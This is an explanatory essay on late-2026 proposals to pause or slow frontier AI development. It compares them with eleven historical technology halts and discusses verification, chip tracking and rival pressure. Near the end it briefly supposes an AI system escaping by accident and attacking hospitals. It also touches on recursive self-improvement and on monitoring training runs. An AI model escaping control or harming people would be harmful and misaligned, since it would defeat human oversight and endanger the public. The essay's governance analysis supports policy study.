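In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators much the same access as employees, democratic governments and the industry would manage the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek an understanding with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips.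 Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others and has since begun working with such evaluators.

In June, before the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic had already said it would spend the coming months working with governments and rivals to find out whether a coordinated slowdown was practical. At the time, it was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors with little or no human involvement. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, a computing professor complained of a "hype train", and another sceptic saw no cause for concern in a company using AI to write more of its code. The July break-in probably made the proposal easier to take seriously, but Anthropic would likely have made some version of it anyway.

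Trump refused, telling reporters in September that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". His Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a new model, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Federal agencies therefore cannot create a de facto moratorium on frontier AI by withholding approvals, the way European governments did with GM crops.

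At the end of that month Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, with internal and external auditors to assess safety, and says it does not rule out later regulation. Trump calls this "self-policing". The accord does not pause any AI development, and a company can ignore it without breaking the law. It may still have some effect, since a company that has publicly accepted auditors will find it awkward to dismiss them.

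### The case against a pause

Amodei wants AI development to slow down but opposes a pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". Amodei (2026) gives three reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that the benefits of AI, above all in medicine, are too large to put off. He also thinks companies can build AI safely, because the size of the risk depends on how carefully they work, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

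The first reason depends on how far ahead American companies are. Amodei puts their lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most. A six-week halt would use up only part of that lead, but if the United States stopped alone for a year or more, Chinese companies could well catch up. This is a strong argument against a long American halt, but a weaker one against a joint halt, which Amodei's own proposal for talks with China could in principle lead to.

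Trump makes the same argument about China, and AP adds that he sees AI as driving the stock market. His government's record on chips weakens his case. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell a powerful chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers. None had been shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of that chip to China. But if the government had thought the race was too close to allow any pause, it presumably would not have wanted to let its rival buy the chips.

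Other opponents worry about who would be in charge. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected that Amodei's plan depends on the officials who would have the power to shut AI down, but includes no way to keep them honest. He also expects the rules to protect large companies from competition, because only they could afford to comply. Amodei's proposals apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which partly answers the second objection, though a start-up trying to catch up would still have to meet them.

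Those who want a halt reply that the companies' own estimates of the danger justify one. Amodei said last year that there was a one-in-four chance of AI going "really, really badly". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares building superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities, to Russian roulette. If the risk is anywhere near that large, reducing it substantially would be worth a few years' delay in new medicines. The two sides disagree less about whether AI is dangerous than about whether a pause would make it safer. A pause would help if researchers used the time to learn how to control the models, but not if less careful developers used it to take the lead.

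### The superintelligence bill

The most far-reaching proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill came amid calls from industry and government to pause the most advanced AI development.

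The bill combines a moratorium with a ban. The moratorium covers any AI system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models that may pose risks to society as a whole, and the leading models have exceeded it for several years. During the pause, companies could not train such systems or deploy any they had not already released. They also could not modify existing systems, including released products, or fine-tune them with further training.

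The moratorium would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the safety rules the bill requires. A government can meet these conditions, unlike "broad social consensus" on embryo editing. But doing so would probably take years, and a president or Congress that liked the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty or withholding money.

The House bill would ban superintelligence without setting any condition for lifting the ban. It defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields, or that can act in ways that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also restrict systems that could help to create such AI. That restriction could apply very widely, because AI already does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its own systems.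 People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry.

Neither version has got past the committee stage. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and Sanders plans to reintroduce his.

### The new Congress

Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Investors took the November elections as a threat to the AI industry. Two days after the vote, the Nasdaq index fell 5.5 per cent and Nvidia fell 9.3 per cent. But the Democratic majorities will be too small to impose a pause on their own. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, which would require the support of 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.

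Some Republicans want stricter rules. In November, Republicans and Democrats in the House formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members. They hope to reduce the dangers of AI without giving up America's lead, and their stated aims do not include a pause. Most of the other proposals in Congress are also narrower than Sanders's. According to AP, they include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting, and a "kill switch" that would let companies shut down their own systems. Democrats have not agreed on which to pass, or on whether federal law should override stricter state laws.

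The FRONTIER Act may be the bill with the clearest route to passage. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking it to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Her Republican co-author has not accepted the changes. Democrats are also arguing over who should write the law, since some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI that would take over part of their work.

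The companies have meanwhile moved closer to accepting legal limits. Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for legislation:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test and audit models, and regulators could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable.
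- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- Models that reached certain levels of ability would have to meet matching safety standards, and regulators could stop the training or use of those that did not.

The second and fifth principles would create a public body that could stop a particular training run by refusing consent, which the United States now lacks. The fourth principle is a short moratorium that starts again with each major new model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, exempting safety research. Amodei compares the waiting period to a nuclear reactor's control rod, which keeps the chain reaction from speeding up uncontrollably.

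On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, quotes them as saying that companies should have to show adequate safeguards before they pass each new level of capability. They also want shared standards, so that careful companies do not lose out to careless ones. Both companies now say that they cannot solve the problem by pausing on their own, which fits what happened in the autumn. Each also has a commercial reason to prefer a rule that binds Google and Amazon too.

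Supporters of a ban think this is too little. Casar answered Amodei's essay by promoting his own bill, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some safety experts think Amodei's proposals would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and demanded a pause on advanced AI. That week a new group, Irreplaceable, began a campaign with a budget of at least a million dollars to halt all frontier development. It is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop building nuclear weapons. The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

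Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans and that Democrats may still face resistance from the White House. As of early December 2026, no national government is known to have ordered a halt to frontier training. The only halts still known to be in force are Anthropic's own, and in January the company itself will decide whether it has done enough to start training its next model.

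## Which conditions made halts last, and whether AI meets them

The table compares eleven halts on eight technologies. Halt lengths are counted up to December 2026. "Rival pressure" means pressure to resume because a competing country or company might get ahead.

| Halt | Trigger | Deaths | Form | Length | Exit condition | Substitute | Rival pressure | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
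| Passenger airships, 1937 | Hindenburg fire | 36 | Moratorium, then abandonment | 89 years | Helium instead of hydrogen | Liners, later aeroplanes | Little | Never resumed |
| All nuclear tests, 1958 | Fallout, above all from Castle Bravo | 1 within months, later deaths uncertain | Moratorium by three governments | Almost 3 years | A treaty | None | Strong | Soviet Union resumed in 1961 |
| Nuclear tests other than underground, 1963 | Fallout and the Cuban missile crisis | Same as for 1958 | Treaty ban | 63 years | None | Underground tests | Strong, but cheating was easy to detect | In force |
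| Nuclear power in Italy, 1987 | Chernobyl | About 30 within months, thousands more by later estimates | Closure after a referendum | 39 years | None | Oil, gas and French electricity | Little | In force, with a bill to end it |
| Nuclear power in Germany, 2011 | Fukushima | 1 from radiation, over 2,300 from the evacuation | Three-month moratorium, then a ban | 15 years | None | Coal, gas, wind and solar | Little | In force |
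| Nuclear power in Japan, 2011 | Fukushima | Same as for Germany | De facto moratorium | 4 years to the first lasting restart | New safety rules and local consent | Imported fuel, at a high price | Little | Ending one reactor at a time |
| Supersonic flight over the US, 1973 | Noise of test flights | 0 | Ban by a regulator | 53 years | None | Ordinary jets | Some, from Concorde and the Tu-144 | In force, with a replacement proposed |
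| New GM crops in the EU, 1998 | Mad cow disease and GM food scares | None known from GM food | De facto moratorium | 5½ years | Rules on labelling and tracing | Conventional crops | A trade complaint | Approvals resumed, but farmers grow only one crop |
| Some gene splicing, 1974 | Fear of new germs | 0 | Moratorium by scientists | 7 months | Better knowledge or containment | None | Little, since laboratories everywhere paused | Resumed under safety rules |
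| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Two crashes | 346 | Grounding by regulators | 20 months in the US | Repairs and pilot training | Few spare aircraft | Some, from Airbus | Back in service |
| Pregnancies from edited embryos, 2018 | Birth of edited twins | 0 | Laws and professional agreement | 8 years, longer in many countries | Evidence of safety and broad agreement | Embryo testing | Some, from start-ups | In force |

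### Dread and organised opponents

The number of deaths does not predict how long a halt lasts. American regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people, while the halts on supersonic flight and edited embryos followed no deaths and are still in force. A visible and dreaded harm can start a halt, as the reactor accidents did, but it does less to prolong one because engineers may find the cause and remove it.

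AI has not yet had a disaster of this kind. The break-in at Hugging Face is not known to have hurt anyone. Job losses, which worry many Americans, would come gradually and in many places, not in a single newsworthy event. But a majority of American voters thought AI was moving too quickly even before the break-in, so a visible disaster would confirm a fear many people already have.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers the possibility that world leaders will do little until AI is very advanced and has done substantial harm. In its "Last-minute Wake-up" plan, governments would first deal with the emergency and then set up worldwide monitoring of the computers used for AI. Starting then would be hard because officials would have to find the computers and win their rivals' cooperation during a crisis. By contrast, when the 737 MAX crashed, aviation regulators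 already had the power to ground it and knew where every aircraft was.

Opponents who organised before the event made a difference in Germany, where the campaign against nuclear power was decades old when the Fukushima accident happened. Opponents can sometimes halt a project without such an event. Harvard researchers planned to test equipment in Sweden for a geoengineering experiment called SCoPEx, without releasing any particles. Harrison recounts that Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people, demanded that the researchers cancel the test, and about a month later the project's advisory committee put it on hold. He thinks universities are more sensitive to public pressure than companies that have already invested heavily, so the example may not carry over to AI.

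The strongest counterexample is France, which built its reactors despite having one of the strongest anti-nuclear movements. Airships, by contrast, disappeared without any known campaign against them.

AI has many organised opponents, from residents who fight data centres to groups that want to stop frontier training, but their goals differ. Most of the residents object mainly to local harms.

The companies can organise too. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects AI companies to gain political power as they grow, and warns that they could use their own models to influence public opinion. But well-funded companies do not always win. Harrison notes that Monsanto spent $5 million on a single advertising campaign in Europe, but its crops still failed there.

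### Substitutes and profits

A good substitute is the condition that best fits the cases. In the six halts that have lasted, people had another way to get much of what they gave up. Four of the other five halts stopped something difficult or expensive to replace. The halt on GM crops is the exception, because Europe had plenty of conventional soya and maize when approvals restarted. Even so, most farmers there have kept growing conventional crops.

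A substitute can also change what companies want. Manufacturers used gases called CFCs in spray cans and refrigerators until scientists found that the gases damage the ozone layer. According to Harrison, the chemical company DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to cut CFC use, once it saw that global regulation could create a profitable market for the replacements it was ready to make.

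Harrison wrote in 2023 that frontier AI models have no obvious substitute. This is true of AI as a whole, but a halt on training new frontier models would leave the existing ones in use. An office worker who relies on Claude would lose only the next version, much as passengers in 1973 kept their ordinary jets. The regime Barnett describes would let people keep running existing models, partly to make a halt politically easier.

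Existing models are only a partial substitute for more advanced ones. They may not be able to produce the medicines Amodei hopes for, and an army that expects a rival to build something better will not settle for them. Sanders's bill would also bar companies from modifying existing systems, so the products people kept would gradually go out of date.

Weak economics contributed to several halts, including those on airships and supersonic airliners. German nuclear power is the best counterexample. In 2010 Merkel extended the operating lives of the country's reactors, which Harrison reports was worth about €73 billion in extra profit to the energy companies, but she reversed the decision within months.

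AI does not meet this condition. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. AI also has many uses and several large sellers, so a failure in one product would not leave the industry without customers. AI Impacts expects companies to find it easier to profit from AI than from nuclear power or geoengineering, where most of the benefit would go to the public.

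A short pause may cost the AI companies less than these figures suggest. The journalist Reed Albergotti, cited by UA.News, argues that a slowdown would suit them financially because each improvement takes exponentially more money. Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day it announced its delay, but this is weak evidence because a broker published a favourable rating and the shares joined a major index on the same day. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has more to lose from a slowdown, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs one.

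### Veto points and exit conditions

A halt is easier to keep if it continues when nobody acts. The supersonic ban stays in force until the FAA replaces it, and the German ban until the Bundestag repeals it. Similarly, a medical ethics board can stop a challenge trial simply by refusing consent. In these trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have brought forward covid vaccines by more than a month, but the first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

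A halt can last even if it expires by default. The American restriction on edited embryos would lapse if Congress did nothing, but Congress has renewed it every year since 2015. The default matters most when powerful people want to end a halt, and few powerful people have wanted to edit embryos.

Frontier AI training continues by default because no federal agency licenses it. Stopping it requires passing a law or persuading a company. Data centres do need permits, which is probably a large part of why American officials have halted them more often than any other part of the industry. Amodei's proposed law would let a regulator block a training run, and it would then matter who held that power and whom the public blamed for mistakes. Other regulators get more blame for a bad approval than credit for a good one. AI Impacts sees no particular reason why people would judge AI regulators differently,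 but it is unsure whether governments will set them up with the same incentives.

The cases also suggest that halts end sooner when they have a clear exit condition. The gene-splicing pause and the 737 MAX grounding each had a test that laboratories or a company could pass, and both ended in under two years. The bans in Italy and Germany and on supersonic flight had no such test and are still in force. This may be partly because governments are more likely to write an exit condition when they want the technology back. Airships are the main counterexample. Eckener had one clear condition to meet before flying passengers again, which was to use helium, but he could not get any.

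Actual and proposed halts to AI have every kind of exit condition. The companies that paused judged for themselves when they had done enough, which makes for short halts. Sanders's bill has conditions that a government could meet but might put off. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, proposed the hardest condition to meet in a statement in October 2025. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the statement, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The condition resembles the one for edited embryos, and a halt that depended on it could last for decades.

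### Rivals and verification

Most of the lasting halts did little to weaken a country against its rivals. Germany, for example, was no easier to invade after it closed its reactors. The strongest counterexample is the 1963 test ban treaty, which restrained two countries in the middle of an arms race. It worked largely because each side could detect a forbidden test from outside the other's territory. The two sides could not reliably detect underground tests this way during the 1958 testing moratorium, yet it held for nearly three years, so governments can sometimes stop without being able to check on each other.

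AI has obvious military value, and American politicians treat it as a contest with China, which makes it more like nuclear weapons than nuclear power. Harrison contrasts this with CFCs, which the United States stood to gain from restricting even if it acted alone. He cites estimates that the Montreal Protocol would bring the country about $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion.

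*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to argue that under certain conditions a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a country's own interest. This seems most plausible if its government believes superintelligence would endanger the country that built it as much as anyone else. A government that expects to control superintelligence has much less reason to stop building it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between the United States and China. It concludes that a country that slows down alone exposes itself to foreign progress, while joint restraint benefits both, given its assumptions about the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development. The agreement holds only while each country would still have time to respond if the other secretly moved ahead. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which the paper discusses, would need such an agreement to last a long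 time. Under that plan, the two countries would agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart it in 2040.

Responding quickly to a violation mattered less under the 1963 test ban than it would under a halt on AI. One secret bomb test in the atmosphere would have given a country some data, and its rivals would have known within days. If a country secretly trained a model that could speed up AI research, its rivals would need to catch it early, because its advantage might grow every month.

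*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could see Amodei's plan the same way, since he wants talks on safety while the United States continues to restrict China's supply of advanced chips. Barnett points to a more encouraging precedent, the later START treaties, under which the two superpowers accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

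A partial halt might also be inadequate. AI Impacts notes that the risks of most past technologies grew with the number of installations, so two nuclear plants were about twice as dangerous as one. But if a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, a halt that held in most countries would not be enough.

### Large sites and small copies

Officials can easily find a nuclear plant or an airship hangar, which helps them enforce a halt. But the halt on edited embryos has also held, as far as anyone knows, even though a small laboratory can do the work. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better to AI if powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that is easy to track.

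AI training currently meets this condition. According to Barnett, a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and manufacturing machines. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and training one frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates a halt, but much of his paper is about what would make a halt fail.

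Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to helium in the 1930s. The United States could withhold helium from German airships because it had almost the only supply, and governments that control the chip supply could similarly restrict a country's AI programme. But Ickes's refusal to supply helium did not stop Germany from flying airships, because the Zeppelin company went back to hydrogen. A country without the best chips can likewise use more of the inferior ones.

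A model is much harder to control once a company has trained it. Barnett writes that a trained model can run on a few chips, and that the leading openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A company can delete a model but cannot prove to a rival country that it has deleted every copy. A halt on dangerous models therefore has to start before anyone trains one. A government can close a reactor much more easily because the owner cannot copy it.

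Training may also become harder to find. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At a factor of three, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years, for the same length of training. At a factor of 60, it would need less than one. The range is too wide for a firm prediction, but even at the low end, a small site could soon do today's frontier training. Barnett's regime would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, and that research would be harder to police than buildings.

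Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear plant is recognisable early in its construction. Researchers are working on devices that could distinguish training from ordinary use, but Barnett thinks these need to get well beyond prototypes before they could withstand government tampering. As a last resort, countries could switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm it. But they would then lose the use of existing models, which make a halt on training tolerable by substituting for new ones.

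AI currently meets the condition on facilities better than any other, but it could also stop meeting that one most easily. Barnett argues for tracking chips now, while most are still at large sites, even if no government ever decides to halt AI development.

### Developers who ask for limits

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI now ask for legal limits on their own work. In most of the historical cases, developers resisted restrictions, though the biologists of 1974 and DuPont are partial precedents for developers seeking them. Amodei and Altman can tell politicians that a slower pace is technically feasible, and politicians will find it harder to dismiss them as enemies of progress.

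People disagree about their motives. UA.News reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people to get rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and behind closed doors. In his view, business loses power as an issue becomes more prominent in politics, and AI is now very prominent. In *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson (2026) takes the sudden agreement among AI leaders as a bad sign in itself, though it could equally mean that they all saw the same evidence.

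Whatever their motives, AI companies may not be free to slow down together. The authorities might treat such an agreement between competitors as an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. A statute requiring a slowdown would settle the question and also bind companies that have not asked for limits.

Developers' support makes a halt easier to start but does not make it last. The biologists wanted to get back to their experiments and did so within seven months. Amodei opposes a pause but wants to build powerful AI more slowly, so his support would probably end around the time Anthropic began to lose its place at the frontier because of a moratorium.

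### When a shock speeds a technology up

A shocking event can also lead a country to spend heavily on a technology. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that a rocket able to do this could also carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. President Eisenhower played down the danger, but Congress and the press did not. When an American rocket carrying a small satellite exploded on its launch pad that December, in front of television cameras, the government tried again.

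Within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik, Congress created NASA and funded science education. By 1966 NASA received more than 4 per cent of federal spending. In January 1967 a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in their Apollo capsule, and NASA flew no crews for about twenty months while engineers redesigned the capsule. Astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969. The fire was a visible, dreadful accident in an expensive programme that many people already criticised, but the Soviet Union was competing and engineers knew how to make the capsule safer.

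The United States and the Soviet Union also show that rivalry does not always lead to a race. The obvious response to Sputnik was to catch up, and the United States opened NASA in October 1958. At the end of that month, the country also stopped testing nuclear weapons. Fallout from each side's tests was harming people everywhere, so both had something to gain by stopping.

AI could produce either kind of shock. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a low reported cost, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". If an American company's agents caused a disaster at home, the public would be more likely to demand a halt. If a Chinese system attacked American hospitals, many politicians would demand better American AI to defend them, even if the system had escaped by accident and China was just as frightened.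 Hatz's review includes a study of the space race that stresses national prestige and suggests a parallel with AI, so the United States and China might also race more for prestige than for security.

### What earlier comparisons found

AI Impacts has studied how often people give up a tempting technology, using geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials as cases. In an early report on this work, *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) estimates the value at stake in these cases at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars. He concludes that social norms can restrain even a very valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them.

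Korzekwa admits that his writing sounds more confident than he is. His biggest doubt is whether anyone was really tempted to pursue these technologies, because a company that built a nuclear plant could not charge the public for cleaner air. The project has three cases, mostly the work of one researcher, so it can show that restraint is possible but not how common it is. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists airships, GM crops and CFCs as plausible cases, but AI Impacts had not investigated them.

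Harrison also estimated how much protest mattered in several cases besides GM crops: 30 to 60 percentage points for the cancellation of SCoPEx, 20 to 40 for President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze in the 1980s, 10 to 30 for Germany's nuclear phase-out, and 5 to 25 for the first national bans on CFCs. These ranges are his opinions after only two to five hours on each case, and he warns that he may have missed important factors. He also chose cases in which people had protested and a government or company had changed course, so his list is little help in estimating how often protest fails.

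*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the researcher Matthijs Maas, covers a much wider range of possible cases of technological restraint, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet version of the internet. Maas notes that governments abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. He argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember only the weapons that countries built.

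That is a good answer to the claim that nobody ever gives up a powerful technology, but many of the candidates may have failed for ordinary reasons. Maas suggests, for instance, that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. But the batteries of the time also gave them a short range, which alone could explain why most buyers preferred petrol.

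Maas thinks past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and earned nothing in the meantime, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged these conditions absent or weaker for AI. Public dislike of AI has grown since then, but companies now earn far more from the unfinished technology, and no single institution controls it.

The eleven halts in the table have the same weaknesses. This comparison starts mostly from well-known halts, and it is easy to identify a substitute or a veto point once the outcome is known. The cases are also not independent, because three concern nuclear power, two concern the same weapons tests, and fear of fallout had already shaped what people thought of reactors. Eight conditions, each present or absent, allow 256 combinations, so eleven cases cannot show which condition made the halts last. The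 outcomes could also change, since Italy's halt and the supersonic ban could both end within a few years.

The cases can disprove general claims, such as the claim that a lasting halt needs a deadly accident. They also make some explanations more plausible than others. Substitutes for the technology were available in halts that differed in almost every other way. This is a decent reason to think substitutes matter, but it doesn't let us estimate the probability of a halt to AI. Hatz similarly thinks the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it helps people see which policies would not work for AI.

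### Wooldridge's analogy

Wooldridge expects commercial pressure to cause an AI disaster. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) gives two of his examples, a lethal software update for driverless cars and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. The article also reports his view that such a failure could permanently damage trust in AI.

Such a disaster is quite possible, but it probably would not do to AI what he says the Hindenburg did to airships. A faulty update would be a specific cause, and regulators could take one company's cars off the road, as California did with Cruise's, while others kept driving. After an airline breach, airlines would probably disconnect the system responsible and demand better security. Both would be more like the 737 MAX crashes than the end of the airship. Even a lasting loss of trust might not stop AI, since the French kept their reactors after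 they stopped believing officials about Chernobyl.

Airships were unusually easy to abandon because only one company still flew passengers in them. It relied on public money, a single foreign government controlled the helium it needed, and a faster substitute was about to arrive. AI has many uses, several rich developers and no replacement in sight. The closest similarity is its dependence on a few chip makers, but this would help a halt last only if the governments that control the chip supply decided to restrict it.

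The analogy works better for AI agents that work unsupervised with open access to the internet. Hydrogen passenger airships disappeared because the danger came from the gas that kept them in the air. These agents could disappear too if they caused a deadly accident, because customers could switch to agents that work in closed environments under human supervision. Companies would then abandon the design but go on training frontier models.

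For frontier training, the 1963 test ban is a better guide than the Hindenburg. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up a dangerous activity that each could detect, nuclear testing in the atmosphere, and kept testing underground, which satisfied their armed forces. A comparable agreement on AI would limit the largest training runs, let inspectors monitor the chips and leave existing models in use. An accident could make governments willing to sign one. They would still need a way to verify compliance, which is harder than in 1963, and to agree before someone trained a model too dangerous to copy.
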